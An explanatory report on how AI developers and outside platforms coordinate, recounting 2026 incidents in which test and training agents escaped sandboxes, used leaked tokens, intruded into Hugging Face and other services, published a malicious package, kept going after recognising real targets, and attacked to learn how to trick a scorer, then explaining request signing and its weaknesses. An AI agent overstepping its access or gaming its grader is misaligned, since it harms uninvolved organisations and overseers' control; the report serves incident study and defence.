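# Coordination duties between AI developers and the platforms their agents can reach

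## Who the parties are and how agents reach outside services

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending web requests or running code. The companies that train these models run agents, and so do their testing partners and paying customers. During a task, an agent may read a public code repository, download a dataset, install software or open an account, and each of these actions reaches a computer that belongs to someone else. That computer's owner usually had no part in the decision to start the agent. Coordination duties are what the owner and the party running the agent owe each other. They cover how that party marks its agents' traffic, which access rules and limits it respects, whom the owner can contact, and who must tell whom when something goes wrong.

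In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, which made agents' access to outside services a security matter rather than a routine administrative one. Ordinary agent traffic was already growing fast. AI World (2026) found that the share of proposed code changes with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across 1 million open-source repositories. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, cites network data showing that web crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

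### The parties

A developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains AI models and runs agents built on them. A platform is an outside service that agents can reach. The operator is whoever starts an agent and can stop it. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, with its own logs.

An agent's operator is not always its developer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. The models that went outside the exercise's limits came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI was the operator. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its own security team noticed odd traffic, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

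Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, required four properties: autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer. Write access matters most to a platform because it lets an agent change things. A system that only fetches pages would not qualify, but platforms have reason to care about it too because it uses up a site's capacity.

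The platforms that matter most here are those software developers use every day. A code host such as GitHub stores projects' source code and change history. Strangers can propose a change, called a pull request, and a project's maintainer accepts or refuses it. A model hub does something similar for trained AI models and the data behind them. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications. A hub also runs software over what people upload, for instance to preview the first rows of a dataset, so a hostile upload can run code on the hub's machines.

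A package registry, such as PyPI for the Python language, publishes software components that other programs install by name. Installation is often automatic, so a bad package spreads quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a bad package published by an Anthropic agent stayed up for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Cloud sandbox providers, which rent out isolated computers for running code, are also platforms.

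### What a platform can see in a request

On the web, a client program connects to a server and sends a request, which names a resource and a method (GET to read something, POST to submit something), and the server sends back a response. These terms come from *HTTP Semantics*, the basic web standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Its term "user agent" is unrelated to AI and means any program that initiates a request, from a browser to the software in a light bulb.

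A request carries header fields, which are labelled lines of information about the request and its sender. The User-Agent field gives the name and version of the client software, such as "curl/7.64.1" for the download tool curl in the standard's sample request. The client supplies this string itself and can put anything in it. Another field, From, holds the email address of the human in control. The IETF recommends that robots send it so that a site can reach the person responsible when a robot misbehaves.

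The server also receives an IP address, the numerical address the connection comes from. If the traffic comes from a rented cloud machine, that address belongs to the cloud company and may reveal little about the tenant who sent it. If the request passed through a relay, the platform sees the relay's address instead. The AISI agent that caused the most trouble used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

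Many requests also carry an access token, a string of characters that a platform issues to a user and a program presents in place of a password. The platform usually treats whoever presents the token as the account holder, so an agent that finds and uses a leaked token looks like a legitimate customer.

HTTP has no field to identify which requests belong to the same agent run. It treats each request as independent, and the standard forbids servers from assuming that two requests on one connection come from the same client unless the connection is secured and specific to that client. A platform that receives ten thousand requests from one agent on one task has to work out for itself that they are related.

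An operator can log, sign, slow or block its agents' traffic if they reach the internet through a controlled point called an outbound gateway. (The HTTP standard would call this a proxy, and uses "gateway" for a machine on the receiving side.) Before July 2026, OpenAI had controls of this kind in its research environment. An internal mirror supplied software packages, and for some workloads a web cache supplied pages. According to the company's technical report, the risks it considered included uncontrolled outbound traffic and too little visibility into which model was doing what on the network. Its agents then reached the open internet by exploiting flaws in the mirror software.

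### Three routes to a platform

Agents reach outside services from a developer's own training and testing, from a hosted product that acts for a user, or from a customer or stranger who runs the model independently. The last case differs a good deal depending on whether the person uses the developer's API (an interface for sending requests from a customer's software to a model on the developer's servers) or has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

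| Route | Who holds the logs | Who can stop the run | Who knows its purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's training and testing | The developer, the testing partner, or both | Whoever runs the environment; the developer can also cut off the model | The developer and any partner who set the task |
| Hosted product acting for a user | The developer; the user sees part of the record | The developer, and usually the user | The user; the developer has the instructions |
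| Customer's agent through an API | The customer has the actions; the developer has what went into and came out of the model | The customer; the developer can refuse further requests | The customer; the developer has to infer it |
| Agent on downloaded weights | Whoever runs it, if they keep logs | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

Testing leaves the fullest records, but it also produces some of the riskiest traffic. Developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Agents can also reach platforms during training. In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run lacked a file it needed and searched Hugging Face with a token someone had left exposed. A developer can know the purpose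 of a run and still be wrong about its conditions. In the three cases Anthropic disclosed, the company and its testing partner, Irregular, both wrongly believed the test machines had no internet access.

Part of the difficulty with hosted products is classifying them. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) points out that a browser fetches a page to show it to one person, while a crawler fetches many pages for an index or a training set. Like a browser, an AI search agent fetches a page on demand for one person, but it passes the page to software. Vendors disagree about whether rules written for crawlers apply to it.

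Where a product runs also affects how its traffic looks to a platform. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so its traffic comes from OpenAI's infrastructure. Six of the 30 products in the index instead use browser-like User-Agent strings and residential or local IP addresses, which make them look like a person at home. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but found none for four others that operate autonomously.

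When a customer builds its own agent, several companies may each know only part of how it works and what it is used for. HubSpot, a business-software company, lets customers configure agents that start on a trigger, such as a change in a database, with no person involved. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model, which comes from a third company, OpenAI.

When someone runs a model from downloaded weights, its developer is not involved. In July, Hugging Face's investigators analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as a benefit that no attacker data or credentials left those machines. An attacker could run the model with the same privacy, and the company that trained GLM-5.2 would have no log of the run and no way to stop it.

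### The information gap

A platform can see what an agent did on its systems without knowing which model was behind it. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and could reconstruct the timeline in hours, but it did not know which model had driven the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It therefore could not tell whether there was a developer to contact.

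An operator may have records of what its agent did and still not notice the effects. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April 2026, but the company only began the review that uncovered it on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

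Contact between a developer and a platform is not enough to connect what each knows about an incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find signs that its agents might have been the intruder until 20 July. Comparing details connected the two investigations. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response.

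A platform can close the security holes it finds on its own side, but it needs the operator to end an agent's run and to give a full account of what the agent took and where it put it. Who sent the traffic may hardly matter to a platform's defences if they work equally well against everyone. Staufer and colleagues suggest that trusting nobody by default can lead to sturdier security, and AISI names ordinary good security practice as the most effective response. Sharing the operator's account is risky because the logs may contain a victim's secrets. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts from publication to protect the organisations affected. A workable arrangement has to share a few useful facts quickly and withhold the rest.

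### Where a duty can come from

Law binds a company whether or not it agreed, and courts or regulators enforce it, but it had a large gap for incidents of this kind. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the public knew of the intrusion only because two companies chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier-model risks would have required them to alert even a government body. Her claim is about rules written for advanced AI, not older law on computer intrusion and data breaches.

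A contract binds only those who accept it, and users typically accept a platform's terms of service by opening an account. After AISI reported its agents' behaviour, GitHub confirmed that some of that behaviour had violated its terms.

A technical standard specifies how to do something so that systems built by different parties work together. The IETF writes "MUST" and "SHOULD" into its documents but doesn't fine anyone who ignores them. A standard has force only as far as people adopt it or write it into a contract or a law.

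Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit voluntarily to sealed test environments by default, checks before each evaluation, an explicit scope, and live monitoring. These practices may well keep agents off platforms. But platforms are not party to the commitment, which is between Anthropic and the tester, and none of the practices involves telling platforms anything.

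Most of the available arrangements come from older internet practice. Network and hosting companies keep abuse desks, teams that receive and act on outside complaints about traffic or accounts the company is responsible for. Websites publish a robots.txt file stating which paths automated clients may fetch. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard, specifies bot authentication, in which an automated client signs its requests so that a site can verify who published the signing key. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

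## What happened between developers and platforms in 2026

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' systems during training or testing. To warn one of those organisations, an operator's staff had to notice that something was wrong (detection), work out that their own agents had affected that organisation (attribution) and tell it (notice). A duty to notify does little good if the operator has noticed nothing, so it matters which step took longest. The OpenAI and Hugging Face case has the fullest record because both companies published detailed accounts.

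### Hugging Face in May and June

OpenAI's agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts two months before the intrusion. On 13 May, the agent looking for a missing file used one exposed user token. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and began writing to the site. According to OpenAI, in about an hour that evening they added a file to a repository, requested a new private dataset, set up a small web relay on Hugging Face's application hosting and sent a Google search through it. They also applied for access to two restricted benchmark datasets, then set up a second relay under another user's account. This activity would have looked to Hugging Face like the work of its account holders.

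OpenAI's account of May and June includes no notice to Hugging Face. The first contact OpenAI dates was on 17 July and concerned something else. OpenAI publicly disclosed the May activity on 26 August, 92 days after the agents' first writes, though it may have told Hugging Face privately before then. In a 28 July update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had found "a few accounts" that models had accessed in other evaluations and would keep notifying service owners directly, but it gave no names or dates.

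OpenAI has not said when it discovered the May token use either. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the company's package mirror as a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that this team also saw the writes to Hugging Face. OpenAI may therefore have stayed silent that month because it had not looked for them, rather than because it decided not to disclose them.

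OpenAI says the May activity happened in an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence linking that activity to the July intrusion. A notice would still have allowed Hugging Face to cancel six tokens, and it would have given Hugging Face's investigators one company to ask in July, when they did not know who was behind the attack.

OpenAI had a clearer warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the package mirror as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

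Heavy agent traffic then knocked the mirror offline on 4 July. The next day responders found that an intruder had held administrative control of the mirror, and they took it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, reported a flaw in the mirror software to JFrog, which makes it, on 6 July, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the open internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not grasp the significance of the message board, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen it in late May. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough by itself, since OpenAI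 interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July and agents got out again within about a day of the restart.

### The intrusion and the eight days before an alert

An OpenAI agent first obtained internal secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, agents had run code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, private network and cloud accounts. They copied some private data into public datasets on the site.

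Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's technical timeline, that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. The timeline starts on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing elsewhere. According to Hugging Face's findings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, stored in five datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, "earlier this week" according to its post of Thursday 16 July. By then it had closed the security holes, begun replacing credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, and said it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It also improved its alerting so that a responder is reached within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the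 company down.

OpenAI had still noticed nothing when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July. (The software blogger Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, working from a talk that OpenAI gave in August.)

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. It flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where agents had moved next. According to OpenAI, its agents' activity against Hugging Face triggered no alarm. If the agents had not entered OpenAI's own systems that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to discover the intrusion.

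Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found other links to the runs, including the network name of OpenAI's package mirror and the outside account where the agents kept those files. Also on 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

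By then the two companies had been in contact for three days without comparing their findings. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face's investigators first saw the mirror's name, so it is unclear whether they could have made the connection on 17 July. The 16 July post contained no addresses or account names that OpenAI could have checked against its own logs.

Later findings contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. Staff of two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They told Fortune that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 agents took part.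 A platform can therefore rely on an early notice more for who was responsible than for why the agents acted.

### Accounts on other services

In its 28 July update, OpenAI said that during the same incident its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. The models used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those providers. The models also used public paste sites, screenshot services and similar tools without breaking into them.

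In its August report, OpenAI describes one of the accounts in more detail but names the service only as "Organization 1". The account belonged to a user whose credential had leaked. From 9 to 13 July, agents used it to store attack files, along with credentials and data taken from Hugging Face. Some of the files were public, and OpenAI began removing those only after its 19 July alert. Because of the late detection, material from the attack stayed public for about a week, and a third party could have copied it.

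Agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud sandbox provider. OpenAI's report identifies the application as a copy of CyberGym. The customer had published an endpoint (an address where software accepts requests) that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes without logging in. Agents first ran code there on 9 July and later used the sandbox as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that the company's platform "was not compromised in any way".

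That statement appeared on 28 July, 19 days after the first use. OpenAI has published no date on which it told Modal, the customer, Organization 1 or the user with the leaked credential. In such a case, the developer has two parties to tell, the provider and the customer, because an agent can take over one customer's machine while the provider's isolation holds. A message to the provider reaches that customer only if the provider passes it on.

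### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July, the day its review began, and had identified the three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and wrote to the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It had not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

The worst effects came from four runs in which the fictional target company shared its name with a real one. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real, but it continued anyway. The evidence was in the run records in plain English, but nobody reviewed them until July.

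In a separate run, a different model published the malicious package on PyPI. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, so nobody at PyPI needed to know whose agent had uploaded it. Fifteen systems had already run the package, including a scanner at a security company, and the agent used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing a package from a registry does not protect machines that have already run it, so the owners of those 15 systems needed a warning too. Anthropic counts the security company among the three affected organisations and says it has notified PyPI's team. Its account does not mention any contact with the owners of the other 14 systems.

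In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, which limited the damage, but Anthropic did not learn of the break-in until its review.

Anthropic blames the incidents on its misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. It acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It also contrasts its proactive review with OpenAI's case. That is fair in that no victim had complained, but the earliest incident dated from April, and the review began only after a competitor had gone public.

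### Meta, Google and the later disclosures

Irregular's test environments were also involved in incidents at three other developers. In early August, OpenAI disclosed that a model being tested at Irregular had attacked a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The same week, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Meta promised a report when it finished its investigation, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026).

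Meta's statement did not name the victim or give the date of the break-in, so outsiders could not tell from it whether Meta had taken a day or several months to inform the company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal systems.

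Google's case became public in September. Willison (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and it ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google had known since July but confirmed the incidents only when the newspaper asked. It said they did not warrant public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped immediately. Google's reason for not telling the public would be a poor reason for not telling the three companies, since their passwords or exposed credentials had let the model in.

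People outside OpenAI uncovered other activity from May through their own investigations. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three fellow researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis during a web research task. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

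The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, and Willison wrote about the findings on 7 October, almost five months later. Wikimedia had records of the activity all along, but its staff only looked for agents in them because of reports about other sites.

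Anthropic published a further account on 9 October of what its agents had done on several websites, which it did not name. The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

### Where the time went

The table gives the intervals for the cases with usable dates, counted from the first known effect on an outside organisation. "Detection" means detection by the operator, even where the platform noticed sooner. The table includes AISI's case for comparison.

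| Case | First effect | Effect to detection | Detection to attribution | Attribution to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face tokens | 13 May | Unclear; a team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May | No date published | No notice on record before the 26 August report |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 8 days | 1 day | Same day |
| OpenAI: Modal customer | 9 July | 10 days | 9 days at most | No date published |
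| Anthropic: earliest incident | April | 12 weeks or more | 1 day | 3 days; one of the three organisations not reached by 30 July |
| AISI: GitHub | 25 July | 3 days | Same day | 7 days at most |
| Meta: unnamed company | No date in its August statement | No date | No date | No date |

In the two best-documented cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic went at least 12 weeks without noticing its earliest incident, then took four days to find all three incidents and send the notices. OpenAI took eight days to notice its incident and about one more to identify Hugging Face and notify it. A rule requiring notice within three days of attribution would have changed almost nothing in either case.

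AISI did better because its security staff were watching outgoing traffic. But by the time it shut down the run, its agents had been active for up to three days and a stranger on GitHub had publicly called their code malware. AISI attributes the delay to relying on general security monitoring, without a system built to watch the test as it ran. It told GitHub before publishing on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had dealt with.

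OpenAI lost more time than the table shows because nobody connected the evidence. The team that saw the message board in May, the responders who examined the scanning in June and the leaders who handled the July outage each had part of it. If someone had combined it before 7 July, OpenAI could have kept the tests closed and prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. The three days of contact between the companies from 17 to 20 July mattered less because the agents had already finished at Hugging Face, though they broke further into OpenAI's own systems during those days.

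Failures to notify are harder to establish, since outsiders rarely know what a company knew. The clearest example is Google, which kept its incidents from the public for about two months. The May token use and the accounts on other services may also be examples, depending on dates that OpenAI has not published. In all these cases, the operator considered the effects minor. Google cited the lack of harm, and OpenAI stressed that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The operator judged how serious the matter was, and the platform had no say, although it knows best what an account or credential gives access to.

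### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Outside criticism centred on how long OpenAI took to give details. Three days after its first statement, AI executives were publicly demanding more, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. In late July, Hugging Face, the victim, gave the exact dates of the attack. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's and pointed out that it left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. She also concluded from it that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. The Decoder noted that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

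OpenAI responded mainly with a plan for faster detection. Its new monitors read agents' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If responders cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The plan includes much less about outsiders. It calls for clearer decisions on who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline for those notices.

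The published independent review does not establish who knew what, or when. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. That period excludes the use of Hugging Face tokens in May and ends three days before Hugging Face's public disclosure. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI's lawyers hired, helped check key findings, but the public has mostly OpenAI's word for when its staff learned of each effect on an outside system and when they told the system's owner.

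## Identifying an agent's requests

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the July intrusion in hours but could not tell whose agents had carried it out. They could have traced the requests to OpenAI if OpenAI had marked them in a way Hugging Face could check. Operators already mark traffic in three ways, all with known weaknesses.

### User-Agent strings, IP ranges and shared secrets

The User-Agent string is the easiest of the three to fake, because the client writes it. In *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*, Rijo (2026) reports that Illyes can impersonate Google's search crawler in half a minute. Honest agents also have a reason to send a misleading string. Many of them drive Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and are meant to look like it so that pages display properly. Meunier and Major point out that the same field must then be used both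 to make pages work and to identify the visitor.

An operator can also publish the IP addresses its agents use. Addresses are harder to fake than user-agent strings, since the site's reply has to reach the sender. But the addresses of rented cloud machines appear on the cloud company's list as well as the operator's, and there is little to show that the operator is still the one renting the machine. Dedicated addresses are expensive, take specialist knowledge to set up and may come with a bad reputation from earlier use.

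A shared secret, which works like a password between one agent and one site, is fine for a few partners. But an agent that might visit any site would need an arrangement with every site. If it gave them all the same secret, any of them could impersonate it.

Few agents use even the basic methods of identifying themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents in the latest edition of their index publish both a stable User-Agent string and IP ranges, and that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Publishing a string also doesn't guarantee that all of a company's requests will carry it. Perplexity publishes strings for its crawler and for fetches its users trigger, yet Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, documented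 undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic strings to get past blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures. The operator holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed a particular text, but nobody can use the public key to produce a new signature. A site can therefore check a visitor it has never dealt with before, and it holds no secret that could leak.

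The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the text. It is still a draft, and the details may change.

An operator starts by generating a key pair and putting the public key in a file called a key directory. It serves this file over HTTPS from a website it controls, normally at the path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The entry for each key includes a thumbprint, a short identifier computed from the key, so the operator cannot choose one that belongs to somebody else's key.

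For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text listing the parts of the request that the signature will protect, which the draft calls covered components. At a minimum these are the name of the site (or the full address) and the location of the operator's keys. The text also includes the time of signing, an expiry time, the thumbprint and the tag `web-bot-auth`, which marks what the signature is for. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The software signs this text and adds three headers to the request:

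- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address that leads to the operator's keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the covered components, the two times, the thumbprint and the tag.
- `Signature` holds the signature.

### One request from signing to decision

Suppose an agent run by a developer at lab.example downloads a public file from a model hub at hub.example at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The names are invented, and the long codes are shortened.

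```
GET /datasets/rainfall/train.csv HTTP/1.1
Host: hub.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.lab.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796119200;
  expires=1796119500;keyid="7Qm...x4E";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:kT3...9w==:
```

The two times count seconds from the start of 1970, so this signature lasts 300 seconds, or five minutes. The label `sig1` ties the three headers together. The text that the agent's software signed looks like this:

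```
"@method": GET
"@authority": hub.example
"@path": /datasets/rainfall/train.csv
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.lab.example"
"@signature-params": (the value of Signature-Input, from the bracket on)
```

The hub's server then works through the following steps.

1. It reads the headers, checks the tag and compares the two times with its own clock.
2. It looks in its cache for this combination of key directory and thumbprint. If the lab's agents have never visited before, it finds nothing and fetches the directory from agents.lab.example. A stranger supplied that address, so the server refuses redirects, limits the size of the file and the time it will wait, and avoids addresses inside its own network.
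3. It picks out the key with the matching thumbprint and rebuilds the signed text from the request that actually arrived.
4. It checks the signature against that text. If anyone changed the path on the way, the check fails.

Meunier and Major classify a request as verified if everything matches, invalid if a check fails, and unverified if the server cannot get enough information, for example because the directory is offline. They advise sites to treat an unverified request as one signal among several.

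Here the signature is valid, so the hub can identify the visitor by the address of the lab's key directory. Depending on its own rules, the hub might let this operator's agents read public files and log each download under that address.

Suppose the next request has an equally valid signature, but the agent is using the access token of a customer with no connection to the lab and trying to write to that customer's repository. The signature doesn't authorize the write, but it lets the hub see that a lab's agent is using a customer's token, which is a good reason to hold the request and ask the customer. OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face with strangers' tokens on 26 May. If their requests had been signed, the site could have seen that a single operator was behind several unrelated accounts.

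### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. A criminal can register a domain and publish a key directory as easily as a lab can.

A signature does not prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity. The signer also may not be the party giving the instructions. Cloudflare publishes signing keys for Browser Run, a service that operates browsers for its customers and their agents, and lists it as an intermediary that end users can control. A signature from Browser Run identifies the service but not the customer using it.

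Anyone who obtains a signed request, such as a company relaying the traffic, can replay its signature until it expires. How they can use the signature depends on what it covers.

| Covered parts | What a copied signature still allows |
| --- | --- |
| Site name | Any request to that site, including a write |
| Site name, method and path | The same method and path, with a different query or body |
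| Method and full address | The same method and address, with a different body |
| Method, full address and a digest of the body | An exact repeat |

The draft requires the signature to cover only the parts of the request listed in the first row, plus the address of the keys. A site that receives a signed request still cannot reuse it against a different site, because the signature covers the site's name. To stop exact repeats, a site can require a one-time value in each signature and remember the values it has seen, but the draft leaves this choice to the site.

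An operator replaces a key by publishing the new one beside the old one and later removing the old one. The directory's address stays the same, so sites still recognise the agent. The operator can't quickly cancel a stolen key, because sites keep copies of the directory for as long as its cache setting allows. In the draft's example this is one day, so a thief could continue to sign as the operator for up to a day after the operator removed the key. If the directory is offline, sites should keep the keys they have so that a short outage doesn't make all of the operator's agents unverifiable.

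Meunier and Major require sites to look up a key together with the address named in the request's header, so that an attacker can't pass off a request as someone else's. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example, and the hub stores it after an ordinary visit. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names agents.lab.example in the header. A hub that searches its cache by thumbprint alone will find the attacker's key, verify the signature and wrongly attribute the request to the lab. The lab could not detect or prevent this, because the hub never fetches the lab's directory.

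An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at another. The protocol is meant to help platforms recognise honest clients, and it doesn't prevent this. A signature is therefore a better basis for granting access than for denying it. A platform can safely give more access to an address with a year of good behaviour, but an operator whose address is blocked can return for the price of a new domain.

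### The Signature Agent Card

A key directory contains an agent's keys but doesn't explain what the agent is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a second file that would describe the agent. The latest draft, dated 27 October 2026, is still an individual proposal rather than a working-group document.

The card can give the agent's name, a page about it and a list of contacts, typically email addresses. It can state the operator's purpose in collecting data and whether a user's action or an automatic crawl triggers the requests. Another field gives the expected rate, for instance an average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100. Other fields cover the name that identifies the agent in robots.txt and its list of IP addresses, in a common format that Illyes drafted in October. Nearly every field is optional, and the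 formats for the purpose and the rate are not yet settled.

All of these fields are the operator's own claims, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid software that reads the card from treating them as verified behaviour. Some are still useful. A platform can test a contact address by writing to it, and it can compare a declared rate with its logs. If the operator declared 10 requests a second and the agent sends 500, the agent is probably malfunctioning, and the platform can cite the declared rate when it reports the problem to the operator.

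The card has no separate field for an emergency contact or for a contact who can answer questions about a particular run. Messages to a bot support address may go unanswered outside working hours. The two drafts also need reconciling. Guerreiro and colleagues write that the signing protocol currently forbids the setting that points a site to a card, although the September text defines it.

### Who signs and who checks

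Adoption has grown since Staufer and colleagues collected their data. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent in production, and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs requests by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which host or protect other companies' websites, verify signatures. Lumar still calls the protocol niche on the open web.

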